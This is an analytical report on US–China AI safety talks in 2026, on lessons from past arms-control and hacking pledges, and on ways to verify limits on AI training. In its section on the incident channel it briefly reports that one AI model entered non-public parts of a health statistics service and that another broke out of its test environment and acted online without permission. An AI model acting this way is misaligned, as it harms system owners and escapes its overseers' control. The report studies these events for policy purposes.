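Russia joined the United States and China in a declaration on 19 November 2026, when Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The main points listed in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) are reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and an old vow never to fight a nuclear war; AI is not among them.

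### Three summits in 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that visit covers aircraft, beef and Iran but not AI. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

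US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. China did not announce a subject or a date for the talks.

China had its own reasons to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society traces them to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Beijing at first suspected hype, but then began to worry that American companies would build such tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed.

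The talks took four months to begin, not four to eight weeks. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade, and their teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry counted the AI discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

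Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both the same day and said the next round was due in November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". The difference would matter if China ever argued that an accident with an ordinary model did not need reporting because the model was not "SI".

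On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list either subject. A week later the governments had not announced a date for the talks (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

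Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and does not report that Trump agreed to it. Bessent said in a television interview the day after the meeting that the leaders had reached an understanding on military decisions, but Xinhua's account does not mention one.

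Trump gave a different summary. He told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If that is accurate, the leaders agreed on a phrase without defining it, and there is no secret document setting out the guardrails.

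It is also doubtful that the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a session, and neither government appears to have announced one since. Officials may still have met quietly around the summit.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What only one side has stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risk | Talks on AI risk | Each side's complaints about the other |
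| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same | Nothing of substance |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments | The subject and timing (US) |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue by November, incident channel | Dialogue in November, incident channel | The shared term "super intelligence" (US) |
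| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, "minimum guardrails" | Xi's call for AI to stay under human control | The military understanding and the guardrails (US) |

### What an outsider could check

The nuclear promise covers the decision to use a weapon but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system reads the radar data, reports an attack and recommends a response, and a president with six minutes to act approves that response. Both governments could say they had kept their word, because a human made the decision.

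The Shenzhen understanding is even looser. AsiaOne reports that Bessent gave a third version of it in the same interview as the other two: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under this version, a commander could approve an operation at dawn and let software choose every target for the rest of the day. An outside observer could not detect a breach of any of the three versions, because a missile strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

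The incident channel has no published threshold for its use, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. This is already a practical problem. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. In September the company paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment and acted on the internet without permission. If either model had reached a Chinese ministry's computers, nothing the two governments have published would have settled whether the United States had to tell China.

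In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised the same danger in May. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed joint exercises and agreed terminology, which would at least give officials on both sides some practice in telling accidents from attacks.

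None of these commitments has published monitoring arrangements or a penalty for breaking it. Either government could respond to the other's silence on the channel by no longer sharing its own warnings, but neither has said it would. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants exchanges on incidents and testing to be mutual, and says China would not accept a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined.

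Regular review is the only feature partly in place. The dialogue could become a fixed occasion to ask what each side has done, and the leaders have been meeting every few months. But the governments have announced only the next session, not a schedule. That session's deadline was the most precise term in the September package, and the public still cannot tell whether the governments met it.

### The call that China did not take

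Crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The equipment worked, but Beijing thought the United States had to earn a call, while Washington wanted one because relations were bad.

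The two militaries have also had trouble agreeing on who should speak to whom. The Chinese defence minister and Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, both attended the Beijing summit in May 2026 but do not appear to have met separately. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggests this was because Washington has long avoided treating the two as counterparts. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, whose one-page statement gave few details (Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

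The AI channel may avoid some of this. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) cites press reports that it may be just an arrangement for Bessent and He Lifeng to phone each other. They already talk regularly about trade, so neither would have to decide whether the other was senior enough. But neither is an AI specialist, and a warning about a program spreading between data centres would need to reach an engineer within minutes.

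The purpose of the call is also different. In 2023 the Americans wanted to discuss a US action that had angered China, and the Chinese minister had little to gain by listening. Bessent describes a channel through which each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. The government receiving a warning has good reason to answer, since it may need to protect its networks. The calling government is more likely to be the weak point, because it must first hear from a domestic company that the company has lost control of something, and then admit this to the other government.

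### Distillation and chips

A dispute about whether Chinese developers steal American models is running alongside these talks. In a memo before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)).

The method in dispute is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The developer doesn't have to break into a network or copy the stronger model's weights. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

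The 2015 pledge would help little here because it covered only government-backed hacking. FireEye's analysts often could not tell why an intruder had taken a file. With distillation, the commercial purpose is obvious, but people dispute whether anyone stole anything, because the American company sells the outputs. A customer who trains a rival model on them has broken a contract, and one who opened thousands of accounts under false names has probably committed fraud, but neither has necessarily hacked a computer. If a private company did the distilling, the United States would also have to show that the Chinese government had knowingly supported it.

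A new promise not to distil models would run into the same problem that the Wassenaar members had with "intrusion software". Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, so distillation counts as theft only if the original model's owner did not permit it. As far as the published accounts show, none of the three summits produced any wording on distillation.

The dispute also makes safety talks harder. Singer thinks the two sides should compare how they test models for extreme risks but not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. American companies that suspect Chinese developers of copying their products will probably want strict limits on what they share.

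Chips have been part of the bargaining since Geneva. Singer opposes any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would be hard to police, because Washington could not take back chips already delivered and has no agreed way to check the safety measures.

China may not want the chips on offer badly enough. Trump's administration approved sales of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, but Beijing has held up the purchases. Lee describes a dispute inside China between AI companies that need the computing power and security officials who don't want to depend on American technology. Bessent said in November that there had been few orders. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips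 in overseas data centres.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions. The dialogue may be harder to keep separate from that competition, because it began inside the trade talks and involves the same officials. China has protested before by breaking off talks unrelated to the dispute, and it could do the same here over chips. But both governments want the trade talks to continue, which may help keep the AI talks going.

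### Progress or ceremony

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could allow stability to outlast the two leaders' personal rapport. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argue that the talks are valuable for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, a benefit that would not depend on China promising anything.

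Singer sees reason for optimism because the experts have moved closer together. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. In 2024, by contrast, only one delegation came prepared to discuss such risks. This convergence is better evidence of progress than the friendly tone of the summits because it reflects what people in the field have done, but it does not show that either government would hold back a dangerous model.

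Prescott sees mostly ceremony. He contrasts the state dinner in September, where Trump entertained Xi and the heads of American AI companies, with the safety incidents those companies were disclosing the same week. Two days before the dinner, Trump had told the United Nations that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". After the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Prescott also cited a report that China had not explicitly signed up to the incident channel. Xinhua's announcement of 26 September is good evidence against that report, but it did not give the working details Prescott found missing.

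Prescott is right that neither government has accepted a new limit on how it develops AI. The optimists can fairly reply that in early 2026 the two governments were not discussing the subject at all. They have since set up confidence-building measures, whose value depends on whether officials use them.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The issues left for that meeting are mainly tariffs and a trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027 according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

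## Which design features went with compliance

The AI promises between the United States and China are too recent to judge, but seven other commitments have records long enough to compare. The table rates each one on five design features and on how much a party stood to gain by cheating. A high rating should favour compliance, except in the column for gains from cheating.

| Commitment | Specificity | Monitoring | Reciprocity | Enforcement | Review | Gain from cheating | Outcome |
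|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China hacking pledge, 2015 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Detected hacking stayed low at first; American officials reported breaches by 2018 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium | Members adopt the lists but still approve sales to repressive governments |
| Biological declarations | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low for most states, high for one with a secret programme | About 60 per cent of members file; the Soviet Union filed while running a weapons programme |
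| US–Soviet naval agreement, 1972 | High | High | High | Low | High | Low | Largely kept |
| US–China rules for ships and aircraft, 2014–15 | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | High | Risky intercepts rose in 2021–23, then fell |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High | High until 2001, then medium | High | Low | Medium | Low at first, later high for Russia | Both sides destroyed their missiles; NATO says Russia later built new ones |
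| AI companies' promises to the White House, 2023 | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Companies averaged 53 per cent |

### Testing each feature

The INF Treaty, the biological forms and the two sets of rules for ships and aircraft rate high on specificity because each spells out what a party must do, avoid or report. The hacking pledge rates medium because it named an act precisely but made a breach depend on intent and knowledge. Wassenaar members define a tank by its weight but have no rule about which buyers to refuse. The AI companies made some exact promises and some very vague ones.

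Exact wording was not enough to secure compliance. A government can give a precise but false answer on a biological form, and the AI companies scored badly on some of their most exact promises, such as paying outsiders to find flaws. But exact wording made complaints easier to settle. A Soviet admiral could admit that his pilot had broken a rule partly because both navies knew what the rule was.

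Monitoring rates high at sea, where crews watch and film each other, and for the INF Treaty through 2001, while inspectors could count missiles on site. After that, the two governments had only satellites and other intelligence, so the rating drops to medium. The hacking pledge also rates medium, because private companies could count intrusions but could rarely establish their purpose. The Wassenaar and biological systems depend on what governments choose to report, and the 2023 AI text included no procedure for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

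The hacking pledge and the intercepts of American aircraft both suggest that monitoring is not enough to secure compliance. FireEye and its rivals watched Chinese hackers far more closely than anyone watches the biological declarations, but by the American account commercial theft still resumed. The intercepts are stronger evidence, because a pilot who wants to frighten a foreign crew away has to fly where they can see him, so better monitoring would not have deterred him.

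Reciprocity follows the outcomes more closely. The two agreements that produced the clearest restraint are the only ones that rate high on it. These are the 1972 naval agreement, where either navy could have resumed harassing the other the next day, and the INF Treaty, where both sides destroyed missiles and admitted inspectors. In most of the other cases, an injured party had little to withdraw. The United States said it never stole trade secrets for its companies, so it could not answer Chinese theft by resuming its own. A government that files no biological declaration can still read everyone else's. A Wassenaar member that loses a sale to another member can only undercut somebody in turn. The 2023 text did not make one AI company's promises depend on another's.

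However, drafters cannot always create reciprocity. The 2014 and 2015 rules apply equally to both countries, but China had few ships or aircraft near American coasts for the United States to harass in return. Reciprocity was also not enough to save the INF Treaty, since Russia developed its missiles knowing that the United States could build the same kind again.

These cases are a poor test of enforcement because hardly any of them had it. The hacking pledge is rated medium on enforcement because of the sanctions order and the criminal charges, which were outside its text. Hacking fell while those threats were recent, but the timing also fits Xi's own reforms. In the other cases, a party that broke its pledge usually risked nothing worse than a complaint, bad publicity or the other side's withdrawal. The Soviet navy largely kept its agreement under those conditions, which shows that a written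 penalty is not always necessary.

Wassenaar's yearly plenary and the yearly meeting of American and Soviet admirals both rate high for review, but their results were very different. The admirals used charts and photographs to review particular incidents. Wassenaar's members can revise the lists every year without interfering in each government's licensing decisions. The hacking pledge rates medium because its ministers met three times before the talks lapsed, and the US–China naval talks rate medium because China has suspended them over unrelated disputes. The INF commission also rates medium, since the parties could raise disputes there but had no way to settle them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have no regular occasion to discuss one another's declarations, and the AI companies' 2023 promises had no review date.

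Compliance matched the gain from cheating more closely than it matched any other feature. Neither Cold War navy stood to gain from a collision, but China could use the risk of one to discourage American surveillance. In 1987 Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and could get American missiles out of Europe by giving up his own. A government that refuses an arms sale may lose the business to a competitor, and an AI company that skips a safety test saves time and money. Stolen designs were valuable to Chinese companies, but the trade in them was also corrupting Xi's army, so the gain from breaking the hacking pledge is rated medium.

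Some of these ratings are circular, though. The main evidence that Russia came to see a large gain in breaking the INF Treaty is that it broke it. A fair test would need evidence from before the breach of what the state expected to gain, such as military plans or cabinet papers, which outsiders seldom have for Russia or China.

### What seven cases cannot establish

We can't tell from the table which features mattered. It has only seven rows, while six columns with three possible ratings each allow 729 combinations. Some features also occur together. The two agreements with high reciprocity are also the only two legally binding ones between superpowers, and both deal with large physical hardware.

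The ratings are judgements, and whoever makes them already knows how each agreement turned out. Even Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no answers. Changing a single rating here can change the conclusion. If the US–China rules counted as reciprocal, which their wording would support, reciprocity would appear in one agreement that the parties largely kept, one that Russia later broke and one that failed to prevent a surge in risky flying.

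The cases are also famous, and agreements usually become famous by succeeding or failing dramatically. A few hundred routine agreements on radio frequencies or fisheries might show a different pattern.

### Larger samples

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of research on whether treaties work. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the results for policymakers. The team gathered 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and combined the results for six areas: trade and finance, security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea. When Nautilus asked for an overall verdict in *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answered, "Not really." Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their goals.

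For the five other areas, the team compared treaties with and without four kinds of provision. Those with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, had better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, perhaps because a large group working by consensus has to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Wassenaar and the biological working group both have that problem.

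This review provides the best general evidence that enforcement matters, but it applies only loosely to the seven commitments in the table. It covered treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the two Cold War agreements and all the pledges. To combine studies on subjects as different as pollution and torture, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is roughly the size of an estimate divided by its uncertainty. A very large study can therefore produce a high score from a small effect.

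A treaty's results may also depend on which governments sign it. The review associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade treaty, with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the convention may have changed little, and its poor results may partly reflect the kind of government that joined for those rewards.

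Negotiators also choose which provisions to include. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of more than 200 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection and found that only about half set out a formal way to settle disputes. These procedures were more common where the parties faced harder problems, such as a strong temptation to cheat. A simple comparison of agreements with and without such provisions could therefore make them look useless even if they help, because the agreements that have them tend to address harder problems. The review's finding on enforcement is stronger evidence for enforcement if negotiators tend to reserve it for difficult cases, and weaker evidence if only governments that already intend to comply accept it.

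### Do states promise only what is easy?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes, two leading members of the managerial school, doubt that anyone can measure how well states comply in general. They ask how a statistician should count Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They assume that states tend to keep their agreements, and they defend this assumption as useful for anyone trying to improve compliance, without claiming to have proved it.

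They give several reasons why the assumption is plausible. Governments have limited time, so officials follow an existing rule unless something has clearly changed. Ministries run on routine, and an official who proposes breaking a treaty has to persuade colleagues who would prefer to follow it. Governments also don't have to sign treaties that go against their interests, and they may work out what those interests are while negotiating. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, for example, at least eight parts of the US government had to approve the American position.

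Downs and colleagues replied to this school three years later, arguing that states choose promises that are easy to keep. Their evidence includes a survey of American arms agreements since 1945. SALT II, a 1979 agreement with the Soviet Union, limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned. Trade agreements, by contrast, gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block retaliation, and members authorised sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, allows retaliation unless every member objects.

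The INF Treaty is a problem for this argument because it required a great deal and had almost no formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but point out that the Soviet political system was about to disappear. They warn that comparing Russian conduct in the 1990s with Soviet plans from the early 1980s would credit the treaty with changes that had other causes. The warning is reasonable, but both governments agreed to scrap the missiles four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

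Chayes and Chayes wrote too early to reply, but their point about negotiation is a partial answer. If talks change what a government wants, a promise may look easy by the time it is signed because the talks have already had their effect. The dip in Chinese hacking just before Xi's visit in 2015 may be an example. The 2022 review also found larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signature than from the date a treaty became law. But governments that had already decided to change would produce the same pattern, so this evidence does not settle the argument.

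Evidence from the biological declarations partly supports each school. Training has helped more governments to file them, but it would not have stopped the Soviet Union from hiding its weapons programme.

### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how temptation, monitoring and punishment combine. Suppose two parties have an agreement worth c to each of them every year. A party that cheats gains an extra g that year. The other party detects the breach with probability p and, if it does, ends the agreement for good. Each party values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's.

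A party that always complies receives c this year, c·d next year, c·d² the year after, and so on, for a total of c/(1 − d). If c is 1 and d is 0.9, the total is 10.

A party that cheats once receives an extra g immediately. If the other side catches it, it loses everything the agreement would have brought from next year onwards, which is worth c·d/(1 − d), or 9 in this example. Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

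p · c·d/(1 − d) ≥ g

Rearranging gives the lowest probability of detection that will deter cheating:

p ≥ g(1 − d)/(c·d)

If the gain from cheating (g) is 3, about a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it. If g is 12, the required probability is about 1.33, which is impossible, so no monitoring would be enough, however intrusive. Monitoring can deter cheating only if the gain is no more than 9, because the cheater cannot lose more than the agreement is worth.

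Downs and colleagues find a similar limit in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

A separate penalty raises the limit. If the injured side can also impose sanctions worth 6, a cheater who gains 12 stands to lose 15 if caught, so a detection probability of 0.8 is enough to deter cheating. The expected loss is the size of the loss times the probability of detection, so penalties and monitoring are each useless without the other. That might be why the 2022 review found no benefit from transparency provisions, since publishing a breach does little if no penalty follows.

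If the United States had no commercial theft to resume, China had almost nothing to lose from retaliation in kind when it broke the hacking pledge. Only the threat of sanctions could then deter Chinese theft.

### False alarms and slow proof

So far an honest party has had nothing to fear. Now suppose that in any year there is a probability q that the other side wrongly accuses it and ends the agreement. Compliance becomes less valuable because the agreement may collapse anyway. It also gives less protection, so deterrence now depends on how much likelier an accusation is for a guilty party than for an innocent one:

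p − q ≥ g(1 − d(1 − q))/(c·d)

With g at 3 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the value of complying forever drops from 10 to about 6.9, and the necessary p rises from 0.33 to 0.53. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the necessary p is 0.73. A monitor that raises many false alarms can therefore weaken an agreement, even if it catches more cheats. This is a serious risk with hacking, because an intruder can plant misleading clues. Specific wording helps because an honest party knows what to avoid and can show that it avoided it.

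Delay in proving a violation does similar damage. Suppose the other side always detects cheating but needs time to prove it, and the cheating continues until then. With g at 3, the cheating party receives 4 a year until the agreement ends. Two years of that are worth 7.6, less than the 10 it would get by complying forever. Three years are worth 10.84, so it gains more by cheating even though detection is certain. By the American account, in the late 2000s Russia began testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

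The model's harshest assumption is that a detected breach ends all cooperation. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives counterexamples. The Soviet Union broke SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. Neither agreement collapsed, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while those disputes were unresolved.

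A state's threat to leave a treaty over another member's violations is not very convincing if the state still benefits from the treaty. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military forces. The United States complained about Russian compliance but still used the flights to follow Russian activity around Ukraine in 2014. It could show what it learned to other governments without exposing its own spies.

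Egel and Vaynman favour responses that punish a breach without ending the agreement, such as the "snapback" sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Other parties could restore these sanctions if Iran broke the deal's terms and lift them if it complied again. In the model, suspending cooperation for four years is enough to deter a gain of 3 if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is one in two, the suspension has to last eleven years. Temporary penalties also make false alarms less damaging, because the parties can recover from them.

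### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments so often refuse inspections that would make violations easier to detect. An inspector looking for one kind of weapon may also learn how to attack the base, and the inspecting side could then be better off using that knowledge than keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access shows enough to prove compliance without exposing the host to attack, and for some weapons no such level exists.

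Iraq is their starkest example. By 1996 it had no programmes to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but it went on obstructing inspectors. To prove that Iraq had no weapons, Saddam Hussein would have had to open his palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes and also protected him from assassination. The CIA was trying to overthrow him and had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

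Honest governments can also fear that inspection will reveal their weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed thorough inspections of armies and air forces, partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

The navies could avoid this problem because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship from outside the shipyard. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the powers agreed on naval limits but not on limits for armies or aircraft. But outside observers could count ships more reliably than they could judge their tonnage. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. The Americans also cheated,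 building two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000. The British navy thought small excesses hardly mattered, which is probably true of one ship but less clear for a whole fleet.

Careful design can sometimes ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive plants. In the second round they proposed permanent access to a single factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country. Both sides accepted that this arrangement might miss some violations.

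Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always make a deal, however large the temptation to cheat. This is because they assume short periods, so a state that starts to arm makes little progress before the other side reacts. The earlier example, in which no monitoring could deter a gain of 12, assumed a slower response.

The earlier model leads to the same conclusion if the gain from cheating builds up gradually. If the parties check twice a year instead of once, a cheat gains 6 before the next check instead of 12, the agreement is worth 0.5 per half-year, and d for half a year is about 0.95. The necessary p then falls from an impossible 1.33 to about 0.65. Frequent checks can therefore deter a state from building missiles, which takes years. They do much less to deter a thief who copies a complete design in one night, because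 the whole gain of 12 arrives before any check and the necessary p is still about 1.3.

### Technologies that look alike

Some technologies need far more inspection than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 kinds of weapons technology on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need close access when the uses look alike, but that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe expected agreements to fail where both problems occur together, which they call the "dead zone".

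They put five technologies there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, spacecraft since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States have made almost no arms control agreements on these technologies in those periods. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose lack of verification they see as a sign of the same problem.

Spacecraft show how a technology can enter this zone. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from possible weapons, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. When the two governments discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it, and they would not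 open their other space systems to inspection. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

States can often manage one of the two problems alone. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for a bomb, so outsiders need to inspect it. But nuclear plants are separate from most other industry and military activity, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

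These findings make the seven cases harder to interpret. The stricter designs may have succeeded because the technology made them possible. The hacking pledge and the biological declarations concern technologies in the dead zone, while the two Cold War agreements dealt with warships and missiles, which observers can recognise. Yet American and Chinese crews can recognise each other's ships and aircraft just as easily. This makes breaches of their rules visible but does not remove the motive for them, and the rules did not prevent the surge in intercepts.

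Scholars also disagree about why missiles became easier to control. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but by 1972 they could limit their missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the Soviet Union's move from launch pads like those of its space rockets to underground silos, which made missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets. If satellites made the difference, governments should invest in better sensors, but if silos did, they should also ask one another to keep military equipment visibly separate from civilian equipment.

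Political upheaval can also affect how much monitoring states accept. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible by making a rival harder to predict. States that previously relied on informal understandings then tend to write down lightly monitored rules as a precaution. States that had expected their rival to deceive them may risk an agreement with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise to power two years before the INF Treaty seems to fit the second pattern. If so, inspections only partly explain why the missiles were destroyed, because the change of leadership that led Moscow to accept inspectors also made it more willing to give up the missiles.

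## How to write AI safety clauses that can be checked

An outsider can check a promise only if breaking it leaves a trace. AI development leaves many traces. Developers buy specialised chips by the thousand and install them in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. A large training run uses those chips for weeks or months. Outsiders can also see whether a company has published its safety framework and test results. If a model breaks into someone else's computers, the owner may notice.

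Some of these traces prove more than others. Anyone can look up whether a company published a safety report before it released a model, but readers have to trust that the company tested the version it released. Counting the chips in a building shows only what the owner could do with them.

### Ways to check chips and training runs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) are long studies that review the options for verification. Both assume that a well-funded government may be trying to cheat. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips in a known data centre did the work its owner declared, and that the owner had no chips hidden elsewhere. The table combines the two studies' findings.

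| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors count chips and install cameras to show that none leave | Possible now | The host must let foreign inspectors in |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or answer inspectors' questions | Needs little preparation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
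| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |
| Chips that prove their location | A chip answers distant servers, and the delay shows roughly where it is | Needs new chips or an added processor | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the answer |
| Security features inside chips | The chip logs what it ran, for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common, secure ones need research | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy |
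| Devices attached to chips | A sealed device checks the chip's data against the declared work | One version could take under two years to design and test | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and repeat runs | Meters estimate total computing, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computer that does the repeating |
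| Slow links between groups of chips | Each group can answer users but cannot efficiently join a larger training run | Needs small changes to existing technology | Inspectors need continuing access |

The verification methods available now rely on people. Scher and Thiergart expected most other methods to need years of research, though they argue that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. Almost two years later, in September 2026, Scott Singer still described the science of verification as "nascent" and said it was not yet clear what was technically possible (Leicht and Singer, 2026, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

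Much of the research is about accounting for chip time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A banned run would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95 per cent of that time, about 22 million hours remain unexplained, which is too little to hide the run. But four such data centres would together have 88 million, which is enough, and developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites.

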